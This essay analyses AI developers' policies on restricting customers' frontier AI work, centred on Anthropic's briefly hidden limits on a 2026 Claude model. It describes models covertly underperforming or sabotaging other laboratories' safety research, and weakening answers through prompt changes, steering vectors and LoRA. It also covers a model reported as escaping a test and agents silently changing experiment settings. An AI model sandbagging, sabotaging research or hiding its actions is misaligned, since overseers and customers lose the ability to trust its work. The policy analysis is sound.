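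Since then, OpenAI has published mainly on keeping its own models under control. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, covers containment during research, monitoring of internal use, and protection against misuse after release. These priorities make sense for a company whose model had just escaped a test, but they leave open how OpenAI would treat a customer who uses an obedient model to build a dangerous one.

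The frameworks also differ on whether it matters that a customer could get the same help elsewhere. When Google decides whether to release a model that could help with, for example, a cyberattack, it considers what other public models can already do. If a rival's model is as capable and less protected, Google's adds little risk. Google does not list this consideration for releasing a model that can automate AI research. It may, however, accept weaker security against theft if other developers protect similar models no better.

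### The February 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic discussed other developers' use of Claude more directly in its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's activities as a whole rather than a single model. It was the first report under a version of the policy that requires one every three to six months. The main model it assessed was Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable.

Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low". Opus 4.6 could carry out long programming tasks to a high standard, but Anthropic thought the model was far from fully automating research in any important field. Anthropic listed two precautions, which were to keep measuring the model's research abilities and checking it for dangerous goals, but neither limited what customers could do with the model.

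METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, reviewed this part of the report and saw some material that Anthropic had not published. It agreed that the risk was very low, but did not agree that Anthropic had shown this. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of its own staff about how they used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR instead based its agreement on later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

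METR's most important criticism concerning customers was that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up AI research before fully automating it. A model that needs constant supervision can still make a developer much faster, and a developer with weak safeguards could use that speed long before anyone had built an automated researcher. In the July version of its policy, Anthropic accepts that adding earlier thresholds with lighter requirements may be sensible, but it has not added them.

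Two of the risks in the February report involve customers who develop AI. In a section on "acceleration dynamics", Anthropic considers whether it might speed up other developers who may lack comparable safeguards. Elsewhere, it considers whether Claude might undermine the research of another developer that uses it. Because the first risk arises when Claude does its work well and the second when it does its work badly, a measure that reduces one may not reduce the other.

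### Speeding up less careful developers

Suppose a company that spends little on safety uses Claude to write its training software and finishes a powerful model six months sooner than it would have on its own. If that model can help people make biological weapons and has weak safeguards, governments and other companies have six months less to prepare for the danger. This can happen without anyone misusing Claude in the usual sense, because each request might be a harmless question, such as how to fix a slow data loader.

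Anthropic has made a related argument about its own conduct. It gave up an earlier promise to keep its models' risk acceptable whatever other companies did, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". If that is right, it seems hard to justify selling those developers a tool that speeds up their work.

Anthropic also has plans that depend on being ahead of its competitors. If it develops a model that passes the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it promises to delay further development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A competitor that used Claude to catch up would therefore leave Anthropic less time for safety work. This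 argument applies even to a competitor as careful as Anthropic, although it also serves Anthropic's own interest in staying ahead.

However, the less careful company could instead buy GPT or Gemini, or download Kimi. The access-gap formula, 2<sup>L/D</sup>, roughly estimates how much faster the company would do research with Claude than with the best substitute. *L* is the substitute's lag in months, and *D* is still the doubling time of the speed-up from AI.

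| How far the substitute lags | Speed-up doubles every 12 months | Speed-up doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| No lag | No difference | No difference |
| 3 months | 1.2 times as fast | Twice as fast |
| 9 months | 1.7 times as fast | 8 times as fast |

The three-month lag is close to Raschka's estimate for the best open-weight model, and the nine-month lag is within the range that another comparison found on tests with private questions. The doubling times are only illustrations. While AI's contribution to research grows slowly, a refusal by Anthropic puts the customer at little disadvantage, and almost none if another provider sells an equally good model. The argument that customers can switch to a substitute is therefore strong for 2026 but weakens as AI gets closer to automating research. It is also weaker against a restriction that all the leading providers adopt, since the customer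 would then have to use an open-weight model.

When Anthropic makes its own plans, it takes seriously the argument that a model adds little risk if other developers' models already cause that risk. Its risk reports estimate both the risk its models add to what other developers' models already cause, and the risk if every developer had models and practices like its own. Anthropic may decide to go ahead partly because the added risk is small, even when the total risk is high. But if that reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company, must explicitly approve. A customer who says "I could do this with another model anyway" is making the same argument, but isn't required to get a board's approval.

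Restrictions also slow safety research. Other frontier developers have safety teams, which need training code and experiments as much as their colleagues do. If Claude helps a careless developer build a model, it could also help that developer test the model for dangerous behaviour. Whether access makes things better or worse overall depends on how the developer divides its time between safety and other work, which the provider doesn't know. A developer with 5% of its engineers on safety will probably also put about 5% of the time it saves by using Claude into safety. That favours restricting such a company, but not a university laboratory that works only on safety.

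Most model training is unrelated to the danger described in the frameworks. Anthropic wrote its threshold for systems that could replace or greatly accelerate large, top-tier research teams, and it fears rapid change in the balance of power or in dangerous technologies. Jonathon Ready's search ranker will cause neither, and a rule that covered all model training would burden thousands of companies like his to slow down a handful. The acceleration argument supports restricting that handful, if the provider can identify them.

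Critics can also point out that Anthropic continues to do the work it thinks others might do dangerously, using Claude heavily to write code and generate data for its own models. In February, Anthropic argued that developing and releasing its models passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because being a leading company lets it do other things it considers beneficial, such as developing safety practices and informing the public about AI. This may be true, but it depends on Anthropic being more careful than the customers it would turn away. It probably is more careful than some of them, but it is judging its own conduct. The METR review shows why an outside opinion is useful, since METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not the evidence Anthropic based it on.

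A narrower problem with Anthropic's position is that restricting a type of task treats careful and careless rivals alike. If the concern is developers with weak safeguards, the restriction ought to depend on safeguards, and any developer that can show it has good ones should get access. A restriction on tasks is easier to enforce, however, because a classifier can recognise code for a large training run but can't determine whether the company that wrote it has a competent safety team.

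### Sabotage inside a customer's laboratory

The sabotage risk comes from a flaw in Claude. Suppose a developer asks Claude to write a test that shows whether a new model deceives its users. Claude writes a test that looks thorough but misses the most serious kind of deception. The new model passes, and the developer releases it. This can happen even if the developer has excellent safeguards and is in no hurry.

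Anthropic uses "sabotage" broadly, to cover a model that persistently pursues dangerous goals, one that pursues them only in certain situations, and one that makes an innocent mistake when the stakes are high. Anthropic prioritizes cases that could raise the likelihood of a later global catastrophe by half or more, for example from 2% to 3%. It examines eight ways this could happen. Several concern Anthropic itself. Claude could deliberately do poor safety research, hide weaknesses in code, or corrupt the data used to train its successors. The seventh is sabotage of research at other AI developers with large resources, and the eighth is manipulation of decisions in major governments.

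The likelihood of sabotage depends on how people use the model. If the model can't reliably complete complex tasks and humans closely review its work, Anthropic thinks serious harm is very unlikely. If an organisation lets it run large technical projects with as little supervision as a senior employee would get, harm becomes highly plausible. In that case, the model's goals and the quality of monitoring matter most.

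Anthropic can check these conditions internally. Its safeguards include automatic monitoring of how its staff use Claude Code and monitoring of proposed changes to its software. It has much less influence over a customer. In February, it wrote that it knew less about how outsiders would use Opus 4.6, but expected the users to include, "in some cases, other frontier AI developers". Requests from a developer that has a person read every line Claude writes could look the same as requests from one that lets Claude approve its own changes.

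Anthropic rated the overall risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". It did not believe that the model consistently pursued dangerous goals, or that it could deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence. That evidence came from Anthropic's tests of its own model. But a sabotaging model would also have to get past any tests and reviews that Anthropic's customers run, and some of those customers are among the organisations best equipped to catch it.

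Refusing to help with AI research would reduce the risk of Claude corrupting it, but customers would use another model instead, which might be less trustworthy. Anthropic says it tests its models more carefully than most. Better remedies would be to publish the test results, tell customers which tasks need human review, and have another developer's model check important code. A flaw shared by all copies of Claude could affect every laboratory that relies on it, so customers are better protected if they use several models.

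The sabotage risk is also a reason for providers to be careful about how they restrict safety research. Anthropic treats deliberately poor work on such research as a possible route to catastrophe. A refusal deprives the researcher of some of the same help, but the researcher knows about it and can use another tool. A hidden restriction would be harder to distinguish from sabotage.

### How large the speed-up is

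Both risks grow with the amount of research AI can do. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported in the model's system card that it had found no sustained doubling of progress that it could attribute to AI. By Anthropic's own test, the research threshold had not been reached. Anthropic still began restricting customers' frontier development with that release, as a precaution that its policy did not require.

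Claude can have a large effect on engineers' daily work without doubling the pace of AI progress. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with four spent writing code and six spent waiting for experiments and studying the results. If Claude makes the coding four times as fast, the coding takes one week and the whole project takes seven. The engineers can accurately report a fourfold gain on their own work, even though the project goes only 1.4 times as fast. Whether AI progress also goes 1.4 times as fast depends on whether new ideas are getting harder to find.

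Anthropic later published a different measure in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings. The estimate measures how much of the work Claude led, not how much faster the work went. If Claude did that 26% instantly and the remaining 74% took as long as before, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower, because some of what Claude leads may be work that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do.

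For an outside customer, the 26% is better read as a possibility than as a prediction, because Anthropic's researchers have its newest models, software built around them, and a great many chips. In discussing stolen models, Google similarly says it expects acceleration to come from models combined with a company's way of working, rather than from the model alone. A rival frontier developer could build the rest itself and might get much of the benefit, but a software company that subscribes to Claude and trains one small model a year would not.

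Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported a smaller effect on its own work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although AI was automating some components while humans remained involved. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) adds that AI wrote most of the code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The report's two findings fit the ten-week project, in which one stage becomes much faster but the others limit the speed of the whole project.

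The laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview published on November 29. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for any AI help with designing, training and debugging the next models. A laboratory can get a lot of such help without its progress speeding up much, so the remark doesn't strictly contradict the October report. The report is better evidence, because it was a formal assessment of this question, while an interview is a chance to impress people. But if Kavukcuoglu meant that AI had substantially sped up progress, Google would have to consider whether its models had reached the lower of its two research levels.

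Google treats its own experience as a good guide to what outsiders could do with a model in AI research, because it doesn't expect anyone to try significantly harder than Google itself. It can't assume this for weapons or hacking, where someone may try harder than its testers to get dangerous help. The reasoning is sound if the question is who will reach the most powerful models first, but less so for judging how much a weaker developer gains. A model that works like a good engineer adds little to a team of a thousand good engineers, but it might help a lot on a team of ten that has money for chips and nobody who knows how to make them work together. A developer with so little experience may also have poor safeguards, so Google's finding about itself leaves out some of the customers the acceleration argument is about.

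METR's measurements include public models, so they are closer to what a customer can buy. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated models' *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On METR's largely software tasks, the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers a computer can check. On coding and optimisation tasks, they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

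A model's time horizon does not measure how much it speeds up research. A customer whose model succeeds at 27-hour tasks half the time must find out which attempts failed, and if checking a result takes ten hours, much of the gain disappears. The horizon can also double without the pace of research doubling, because a laboratory still has to wait for its experiments. The 3.6 months is therefore not a value for *D* in the formula above. But METR's results do make it harder to conclude from Google's report that AI helps only with small chores and that customers can do little harm with it. Writing a fast kernel and repairing a distributed training program are well-defined tasks whose results a computer can check. METR found public models strongest at this kind of work, and Anthropic chose to restrict it.

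## Anthropic's hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 (June 2026)

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few vetted partners that defend important software. They are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 came with new classifiers to keep people from using it for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help with frontier model development, and for the first two days it did not tell the affected customers about this limit.

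### What Anthropic announced, and where

In its launch post, Anthropic listed three areas that the new classifiers covered: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. If a classifier flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 would answer it, and Anthropic promised to tell the user every time. Anthropic mentioned a fourth area, frontier LLM development, only in section 1.5 of the system card, a 319-page document about the model's safety and abilities. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, which reproduces the original section in full, calls the omission misleading because the launch post appeared to give a complete list.

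According to section 1.5, Anthropic would limit Claude's effectiveness on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as requests to build pretraining pipelines or distributed training infrastructure, or to design AI chips. Fable 5 would answer these requests itself, and the user would see no sign of the limit.

Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Ready gave the figure as 0.03% of developers, but it is a share of all traffic and doesn't show how much the limit affected each customer. If the affected organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, the limit would have affected about 30% of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1). Companies that train large models probably send far more than average, so the true share was probably lower, but it could still have been a noticeable share of an engineer's daily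 requests.

The estimate also doesn't show how many of the 300 requests were for frontier development. Anthropic later said the hidden approach had allowed "very few false positives". Many people on social media were confident that the limit affected far more than 0.03% of traffic, but they had no way to measure the share.

### Three ways to weaken an answer

Anthropic named three methods as examples: changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activations, and adding small sets of trained parameters. Researchers use all three for ordinary purposes. Anthropic did not explain in Section 1.5 how it combined them or how much worse they made the answers, so the details below describe how such methods generally work.

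*Prompt modification* changes the text that the model receives without changing the model itself. A provider's software already combines the user's message with instructions and earlier parts of the conversation. The software could also add an instruction to give only general advice, or reword the request.

A *steering vector* changes the model's calculations while it answers. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them in a series of layers. To make a steering vector, a researcher might run the model on expert answers and on beginners' answers, average the activations for each group, and subtract the beginners' average from the experts'. The result, *v*, roughly represents expertise. When the model later answers a question, the provider's software can replace the activations *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets how strongly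 this pushes the model towards expert answers. A negative α pushes it towards beginners' answers.

*Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* (PEFT) leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. In LoRA, a common version, the model calculates with *W* + *BA*, where *W* is a large table of original parameters and *B* and *A* are two smaller tables of extra ones. If *W* has 10,000 rows and columns, it contains 100 million numbers. If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, together they contain 160,000 numbers, or 0.16% as many. A provider could train the extra parameters on mediocre answers about training infrastructure, then use them only for flagged requests.

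With any of these methods, the provider still has to detect which requests should get weaker answers, and it runs the same risk of mistaking a university for a frontier laboratory.

### What a customer would have noticed

Suppose the engineer whose training job keeps crashing had asked Fable 5 for help on June 9, and the safeguard had flagged the request. Fable 5 would have answered in its usual tone. It might have offered a fix that worked but left the job running more slowly than a better fix would have. Anthropic would presumably have charged the normal price for Fable 5, twice that of its Opus models.

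Critics called this sabotage, and some wondered whether Claude might insert subtle bugs. Anthropic described something milder, writing that Claude would still respond helpfully and that it expected little change in behaviour apart from reduced effectiveness at frontier LLM development. On that account, Claude would be like a consultant who secretly gives some clients second-rate advice. But an engineer who loses a week of computing time to bad advice would have trouble telling it from sabotage.

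People may not notice even a large change in the model. After the reversal, a commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reported that Anthropic had switched them to Opus 4.8 while they were checking the mathematics in a machine learning paper. The commenter wrote that the answers were good enough that they wouldn't have noticed the switch without the notice. This is one person's experience with a weaker model rather than a weakened Fable 5, but it suggests that few customers would have detected the hidden limit from a handful of answers.

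### Why Anthropic limited the work

Anthropic imposed the limits mainly because it was concerned about speeding up developers with weaker safeguards, though it wrote that it remained uncertain how severe this risk was. Its contract already prohibited customers from building competing models with Claude, but Anthropic wanted a technical limit that would also work on "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

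Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic later clarified that it had mainly meant foreign adversaries. Contract terms and account bans do little against them. Alibaba, for example, was able to move its traffic to new accounts.

Anthropic's tests also help explain which tasks it chose to limit. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 made the training of a small language model about 70 times as fast on average, compared with 33 times for Opus 4.8. On a test of writing kernels, Mythos 5's best result was a 431-fold speed-up, and Anthropic considers 300-fold equivalent to 40 hours of human work. Mythos 5 was weaker at deciding what to research. When METR gave it an open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success. Anthropic likewise found that the model sped up its staff's engineering much more than their research judgement.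 A limit on training infrastructure therefore covered work in which the new model could help a rival.

Mowshowitz points out a tension in Anthropic restricting rivals' use of a model it judged to be well short of its own research threshold. METR made a similar criticism of the February risk report. Anthropic could remove the tension by lowering the threshold in its policy and publishing its reasons for any restrictions the threshold triggered.

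### Why Anthropic hid the limit

Anthropic explained why it had hidden the limits only when it stopped hiding them. A visible refusal gives feedback to people probing a safeguard, so a visible safeguard has to be more robust. Anthropic said that adding this robustness takes time, and that by hiding the safeguard it could release Fable 5 sooner and aim the safeguard more narrowly. A visible safeguard would have to flag more harmless requests to be equally hard to get around.

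This was a reasonable choice if judged only by the answers customers received. Mowshowitz, who strongly opposes the secrecy, concedes that this approach interfered least with customers' work while meeting Anthropic's requirements. A harmless request that would have triggered a broad visible classifier could still get Fable 5's full help under the narrow hidden one.

The argument that hidden limits are harder to get around doesn't explain why Anthropic made its other safeguards visible. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* asks why Anthropic did not use hidden limits against cyberattacks, which seem more urgent. The most likely explanation is timing. Anthropic had spent months improving its safeguards against misuse of this class of model, and the one for AI research seems to have been less ready. If so, Anthropic hid the limit as a shortcut to meet a launch date. It could instead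 have launched later, or used a crude visible limit and apologised for the false positives, as it did with biology.

It is also unclear how well the secrecy would have worked against its intended targets. Another commenter on the essay argued that a Chinese developer would soon learn to recognise the weakened answers and treat them as refusals, while ordinary people without the resources to investigate would be deceived. Someone replied that a developer who had never seen Fable 5's full abilities might struggle to tell the difference. That is reasonable, but Anthropic had already said in the system card that some answers would be weaker. A small software firm probably did not read the card or test the answers it received, whereas a rival laboratory had good reason to do both.

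### The reaction and the reversal

Ready objected on the day of the launch that if Claude gave him bad advice about an AI component, he couldn't know whether the model was confused, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden policy had taken effect. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model which becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned AI". He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible restrictions, even if they frustrated users, but asked why it had not used the same kind of classifier for AI research. He suspected that it mainly wanted to protect its lead.

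Willison (2026), a programmer with a widely read blog, wrote on June 10 that this was probably the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the critics included AI safety experts who usually sided with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs".

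Anthropic reversed the decision that day. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Anthropic also wrote on its developer account that, starting that week, flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. It warned that the change would cause more false positives until the classifiers improved.

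Anthropic published a revised system card on June 11. The revision kept the three examples of restricted work but replaced the description of the hidden methods with one of the visible fallback. The new section 1.5 also left out the 0.03% estimate. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic removed a footnote about the alignment of models running under the hidden safeguard. Anthropic listed these changes at the front of the card, so readers can tell there was an earlier version, but they now have to find the original wording in other people's quotations.

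Ball's view softened after the reversal. According to Mowshowitz, Ball still thought Anthropic should have known better but credited it for correcting the mistake quickly. Mowshowitz himself considered the matter mostly solved. Lambert praised the quick change and said it addressed one of his main concerns but did not fully restore his trust.

### The case against secrecy

One way to separate the objections is to ask whether they would still apply if Anthropic had limited the same requests but told the user each time. Ready's complaint would disappear. He would know from the notice that a policy had affected the answer, and he could decide whether to accept it or use another model. Without a notice, whenever he gets a bad answer on a topic near the restricted area, he can't rule out that the policy caused it.

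This uncertainty affects far more people than the limit does. In Mowshowitz's hypothetical example, the hidden limit weakens 0.03% of requests, but customers worry about it on 3%. In a million requests, 300 get a weaker answer and 30,000 leave the customer wondering. He would consider a visible limit less disruptive even if it affected ten times as many requests, or 3,000, because those customers would know what had happened and would have Opus 4.8 to help them. Nobody measured how many customers worried, so the figures only illustrate the argument. But *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that almost none of a group of safety researchers could tell whether their work would trigger the limit, and that the group was very hesitant to use Fable 5. The hidden limit could therefore keep a researcher from using Fable 5 even if Anthropic's software never flagged any of their requests.

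Secrecy also prevents customers from reporting false positives, because they don't know they were flagged. When a classifier in Anthropic's visible safeguards flagged people who studied harmless topics, they could complain, and their complaints helped Anthropic improve it. Anthropic's staff could still review a sample of requests flagged under a hidden limit, but the customer is usually best able to explain a mistake.

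A provider could also widen a hidden limit without outsiders knowing. If Anthropic extended its limit from training infrastructure to all fine-tuning, customers might notice that Fable 5 had become worse at fine-tuning, but they could blame an ordinary fault in an update. If the limit came with visible notices, people who fine-tune models would soon compare the notices they received. Notices only partly solve this problem, because each customer sees only its own. To show how the scope changes over time, a provider would also have to publish how often the restriction triggers and for what kinds of work.

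Deliberately giving some customers worse answers also weakens a safety check. In the June system card, Anthropic again considered whether Claude might undermine research at other AI developers. It thought customers would probably notice steps towards serious harm, partly through "clumsy or inexplicable actions" by the model. But under this policy, a laboratory that noticed strange results might assume it had triggered Anthropic's safeguard and fail to report a real fault in the model.

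*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* compares the hidden limit to scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals. In this case, however, the model was under control and the goal was Anthropic's. The comparison fairly describes what the customer experiences, but it provides little evidence about whether Claude itself is dangerous.

Mowshowitz partly defends the hidden limits. Every AI company trains its models to avoid certain kinds of answers without telling the user each time. He argues that people who accept this can object to how far Anthropic went, but not to hidden limits as such. The two practices still differ, because training that makes a model worse at a task affects everyone who asks for it, so outsiders can discover the weakness by testing the model. The hidden safeguard treated requests differently if a classifier flagged them, so customers could not assume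 that public test results applied to their own work.

A compromise might have kept part of the security benefit. Anthropic could have hired an independent auditor to check which requests received weakened answers, or told verified customers when the limit applied to them. Mowshowitz suggests banning offending accounts, removing their access to Fable 5, or approving trusted ones in advance. All of these options require a provider to know more about its customers, which is difficult, but none involves passing off a weaker answer as its best one.

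### The case against the restriction itself

Other objections still apply after the reversal. Willison welcomed the visible notices but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of restriction entirely. Frontier development is just as hard to distinguish from other AI research as before, and a safety researcher whom the classifier wrongly flags still loses access to the better model. The notices reduce this harm by letting the researcher appeal or switch to another provider.

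Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's project to build an AI scientist, complained that Fable 5 would refuse to help people who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. His examples better fit Anthropic's biology safeguard, which at launch sent most biology requests to Opus 4.8. They don't resemble the pretraining pipelines and chip designs that Anthropic named when describing its restriction on AI development. His broader point, that concentrating research abilities in a few companies slows science, does apply to that restriction.

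The objection about competition is harder to dismiss. Anthropic's staff could use the unrestricted model to develop its successor, while customers could not. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI made this imbalance central to his criticism. Telling customers about the restriction doesn't remove the imbalance, but it does make Anthropic's motives easier to judge, because rivals can show regulators and the public what the company refused to do.

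Mowshowitz thinks the restriction is legitimate even if Anthropic's motives were partly commercial. He argues that a company can reasonably refuse to let competitors use its best product against it. He also argues that a customer who gets Opus 4.8 for some requests and Fable 5 for the rest has lost nothing. Anthropic was not going to release Mythos 5 to everyone, he says, so the alternative was to use Opus 4.8 for everything.

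This is a good answer to customers who feel that Anthropic took something away from them. It is less convincing to rivals, whose position depends on how their tools compare with Anthropic's. The argument also holds only if the fallback is visible. Under the original safeguard, customers with flagged requests got answers of unknown quality instead of a known fallback to Opus 4.8, and they had no reason to ask Opus 4.8 for a second opinion.

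### Apparent distress in the model

Anthropic also considered whether the hidden safeguard might harm Claude. It studies "model welfare" because it is uncertain whether its models have experiences that matter morally. It reports in section 7.6 of the system card that early prototypes of the safeguard caused apparent distress in Mythos 5. Modifying the model while it worked led to repeated reasoning failures, similar to a pattern Anthropic calls "answer thrashing", in which a model keeps switching between answers.

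Anthropic then monitored the model's outputs and internal signals that it associates with distress. The version it launched showed no more apparent distress than the model without the safeguard. This is evidence that Anthropic fixed the problem it had found, but not that the model had ever suffered. The prototypes also illustrate that weakening one ability can disrupt others, which is a practical reason for caution regardless of one's views on model welfare.

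The other concern was that the safeguard might go against Mythos 5's preferences. Anthropic gave the model internal documents about the plan and interviewed it. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic says it had resolved the main ones by launch. In later interviews, the model preferred the visible fallback, though it still had some reservations. These answers are hard to interpret because Anthropic trained the model whose approval it was seeking. Mythos 5 also repeatedly asked Anthropic not to take its self-reports at face value. Anthropic kept this account in the revised card, which is why the card still contains some information about how the hidden safeguard worked.

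### Suspicion after the reversal

In late November 2026, people again began to accuse Claude of secretly sabotaging their machine learning projects. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude als Saboteur?*, traces the accusations to a November 24 post by a developer who uses the name Astropulse. The developer compared a model that Claude had managed for 24,000 training steps with one that Gemini had trained for only 4,000, and took the result as evidence against Claude. He also had Gemini review his other projects, and it reported "active decisions" to slow down his tools.

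Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic employee, replied that the company had not trained Claude to sabotage work. He acknowledged June's invisible safeguards and said they had been in place for Fable 5's first two days. Anthropic attributed some of the new reports to the model being too cautious (Levytam, 2026, *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work*).

The public evidence for deliberate sabotage is weak. Astropulse's comparison shows that one project went better than another, but the two may have differed in many ways besides the assistant. Gemini can identify a poor choice in Claude's code but can't determine why Claude made it. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) found that the accusations rested on screenshots and personal accounts, without full records or repeatable experiments. Asking Claude to explain itself doesn't help, because a model will often apologise to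 an angry user even when its work was good.

Breunig had a similar problem in his own experiments and found a more ordinary cause. Claude sometimes responded to a passing remark by changing several settings in the next run without telling him, and he had to find the changes and start again. A hidden policy at Anthropic could not explain this, because he had the same trouble with GPT and with GLM, a Chinese model. Written instructions to change one thing at a time largely fixed the problem.

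The suspicion also had some basis, because Anthropic had openly limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research abilities during training, and a customer might well find it worse than a competitor at those tasks. Anthropic said it had left related abilities intact and did not alter them while the model was answering customers. Breunig accepted that the claims of silent sabotage were unproven, but thought the events of June had destroyed much of the trust that would have led people to look for another explanation first. Customers cannot verify Anthropic's denial themselves because they cannot inspect what happens to a request on its servers, but an independent auditor with access to those servers could.

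## Visible restrictions and exceptions since June 2026

Two days after launching Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replaced the model's hidden limit with the method it already used for cybersecurity and biology. A classifier blocks a flagged request, and a weaker model can answer it instead. Customers now know when Anthropic restricts their AI development work, though Anthropic warned that the change would also block more harmless requests. Anthropic has since opened exemptions for security teams and biologists, but not for AI research.

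### What happens to a flagged request

Suppose the engineer whose training job keeps crashing asks Fable for help in one of Anthropic's own applications. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes what follows:

1. Classifiers check the question along with everything else the model reads, such as files, web search results and saved memory.
2. If they detect frontier LLM development, they stop Fable, either before it starts its answer or partway through.
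3. An Opus model answers the same request. The engineer sees a notice about the switch, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it.
4. Opus handles the rest of the conversation unless the engineer switches back to Fable.

The engineer can turn off automatic switching. A flag then pauses the conversation, and the engineer can reword the question or send it to a weaker model by hand.

API customers get no answer to a flagged request unless they have set up a fallback. Their program receives a refusal with a category, which is "frontier_llm" for this work. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the program can ask Anthropic to retry the request on a recommended model, or can specify up to three models to try. Fable itself sometimes declines requests for other reasons, and customers can use the category to tell these refusals from a classifier's block, according to Anthropic's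 *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*.

The notice is easier to miss in the API than in the applications. After a fallback, Anthropic can send later requests in the same conversation to Opus, the weaker model, for about an hour. Those responses still include the name of the model that answered, but they lack the marker that indicates a switch, because Fable never received the request. A customer whose program checks only for the marker could mistake Opus's responses for Fable's.

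Anthropic originally hid the limit partly because visible refusals help people who probe a safeguard. Probing now costs money, because customers pay for the text they send even if a classifier blocks a request for frontier LLM development before Fable has written anything. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens (a token is a piece of text, often shorter than a word). A rival laboratory that sent 100,000 test questions of 500 tokens each would pay about $400, which is unlikely to deter it. A coding agent that sends 100,000 tokens of code and logs would pay up to $0.80 for one refusal, 200 times what the laboratory pays per question. The charge therefore falls most heavily on customers who send long prompts, whether or not they are probing the safeguard.

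### False positives in practice

Anthropic acknowledges in its API documentation that harmless machine learning work can trigger the "frontier_llm" category, but it has given only partial figures on how often this happens. Its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that under 5% of sessions triggered at least one of the new safeguards, but gives no separate figure for AI development. The earlier estimate of 0.03% of traffic applied to the hidden version, which Anthropic had aimed more narrowly.

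Anthropic justifies charging for these refusals by saying that, as of September 2026, its false positive rates are lowest for biology, distillation and frontier LLM development. This is mildly reassuring, but frontier development is so rare that most flags for it could still be wrong. Customers would need to know what share of flagged requests really were frontier development, and Anthropic's explanation of the charge doesn't include that number.

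Some of the mistakes probably come from how the classifiers read context. For example, a safety researcher might ask Fable to improve the documentation for an experiment in a project folder that also contains code for training a model across several machines. The request is harmless, but the classifiers also check the files, and if they flag the code, the researcher gets Opus for the rest of the conversation. Switching back to Fable may not help, because the flagged code is still there and can trigger the safeguard again. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message, but a researcher who needs the model to read the code can't remove it.

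Independent evaluators have documented some of the clearest problems. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that classifiers screened every test question for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI model engineering. In Anthropic's applications, Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions instead. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log, so evaluators had to search it to find out which model they had tested. Evaluators who used the API got refusals unless they had enabled a fallback.

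This can change a model's score considerably. Suppose a test has 500 questions and the classifiers flag 50. Fable answers 405 of the other 450 correctly (90%), and Opus would answer 30 of the 50 flagged questions correctly (60%).

| How the evaluator treats flagged questions | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 405 of 450 | 90% |
| Lets Opus answer them | 435 of 500 | 87% |
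| Counts refusals as wrong | 405 of 500 | 81% |

Each score measures something useful. A customer who expects to trigger the safeguard may care most about the second or third. Someone studying how fast AI is improving needs to know what the model could do without the safeguard, and none of the three scores shows that, because the evaluator never sees Fable's answers to the flagged questions. Anyone outside Anthropic who wants to measure how well Fable can build AI will have this problem with the questions that matter most.

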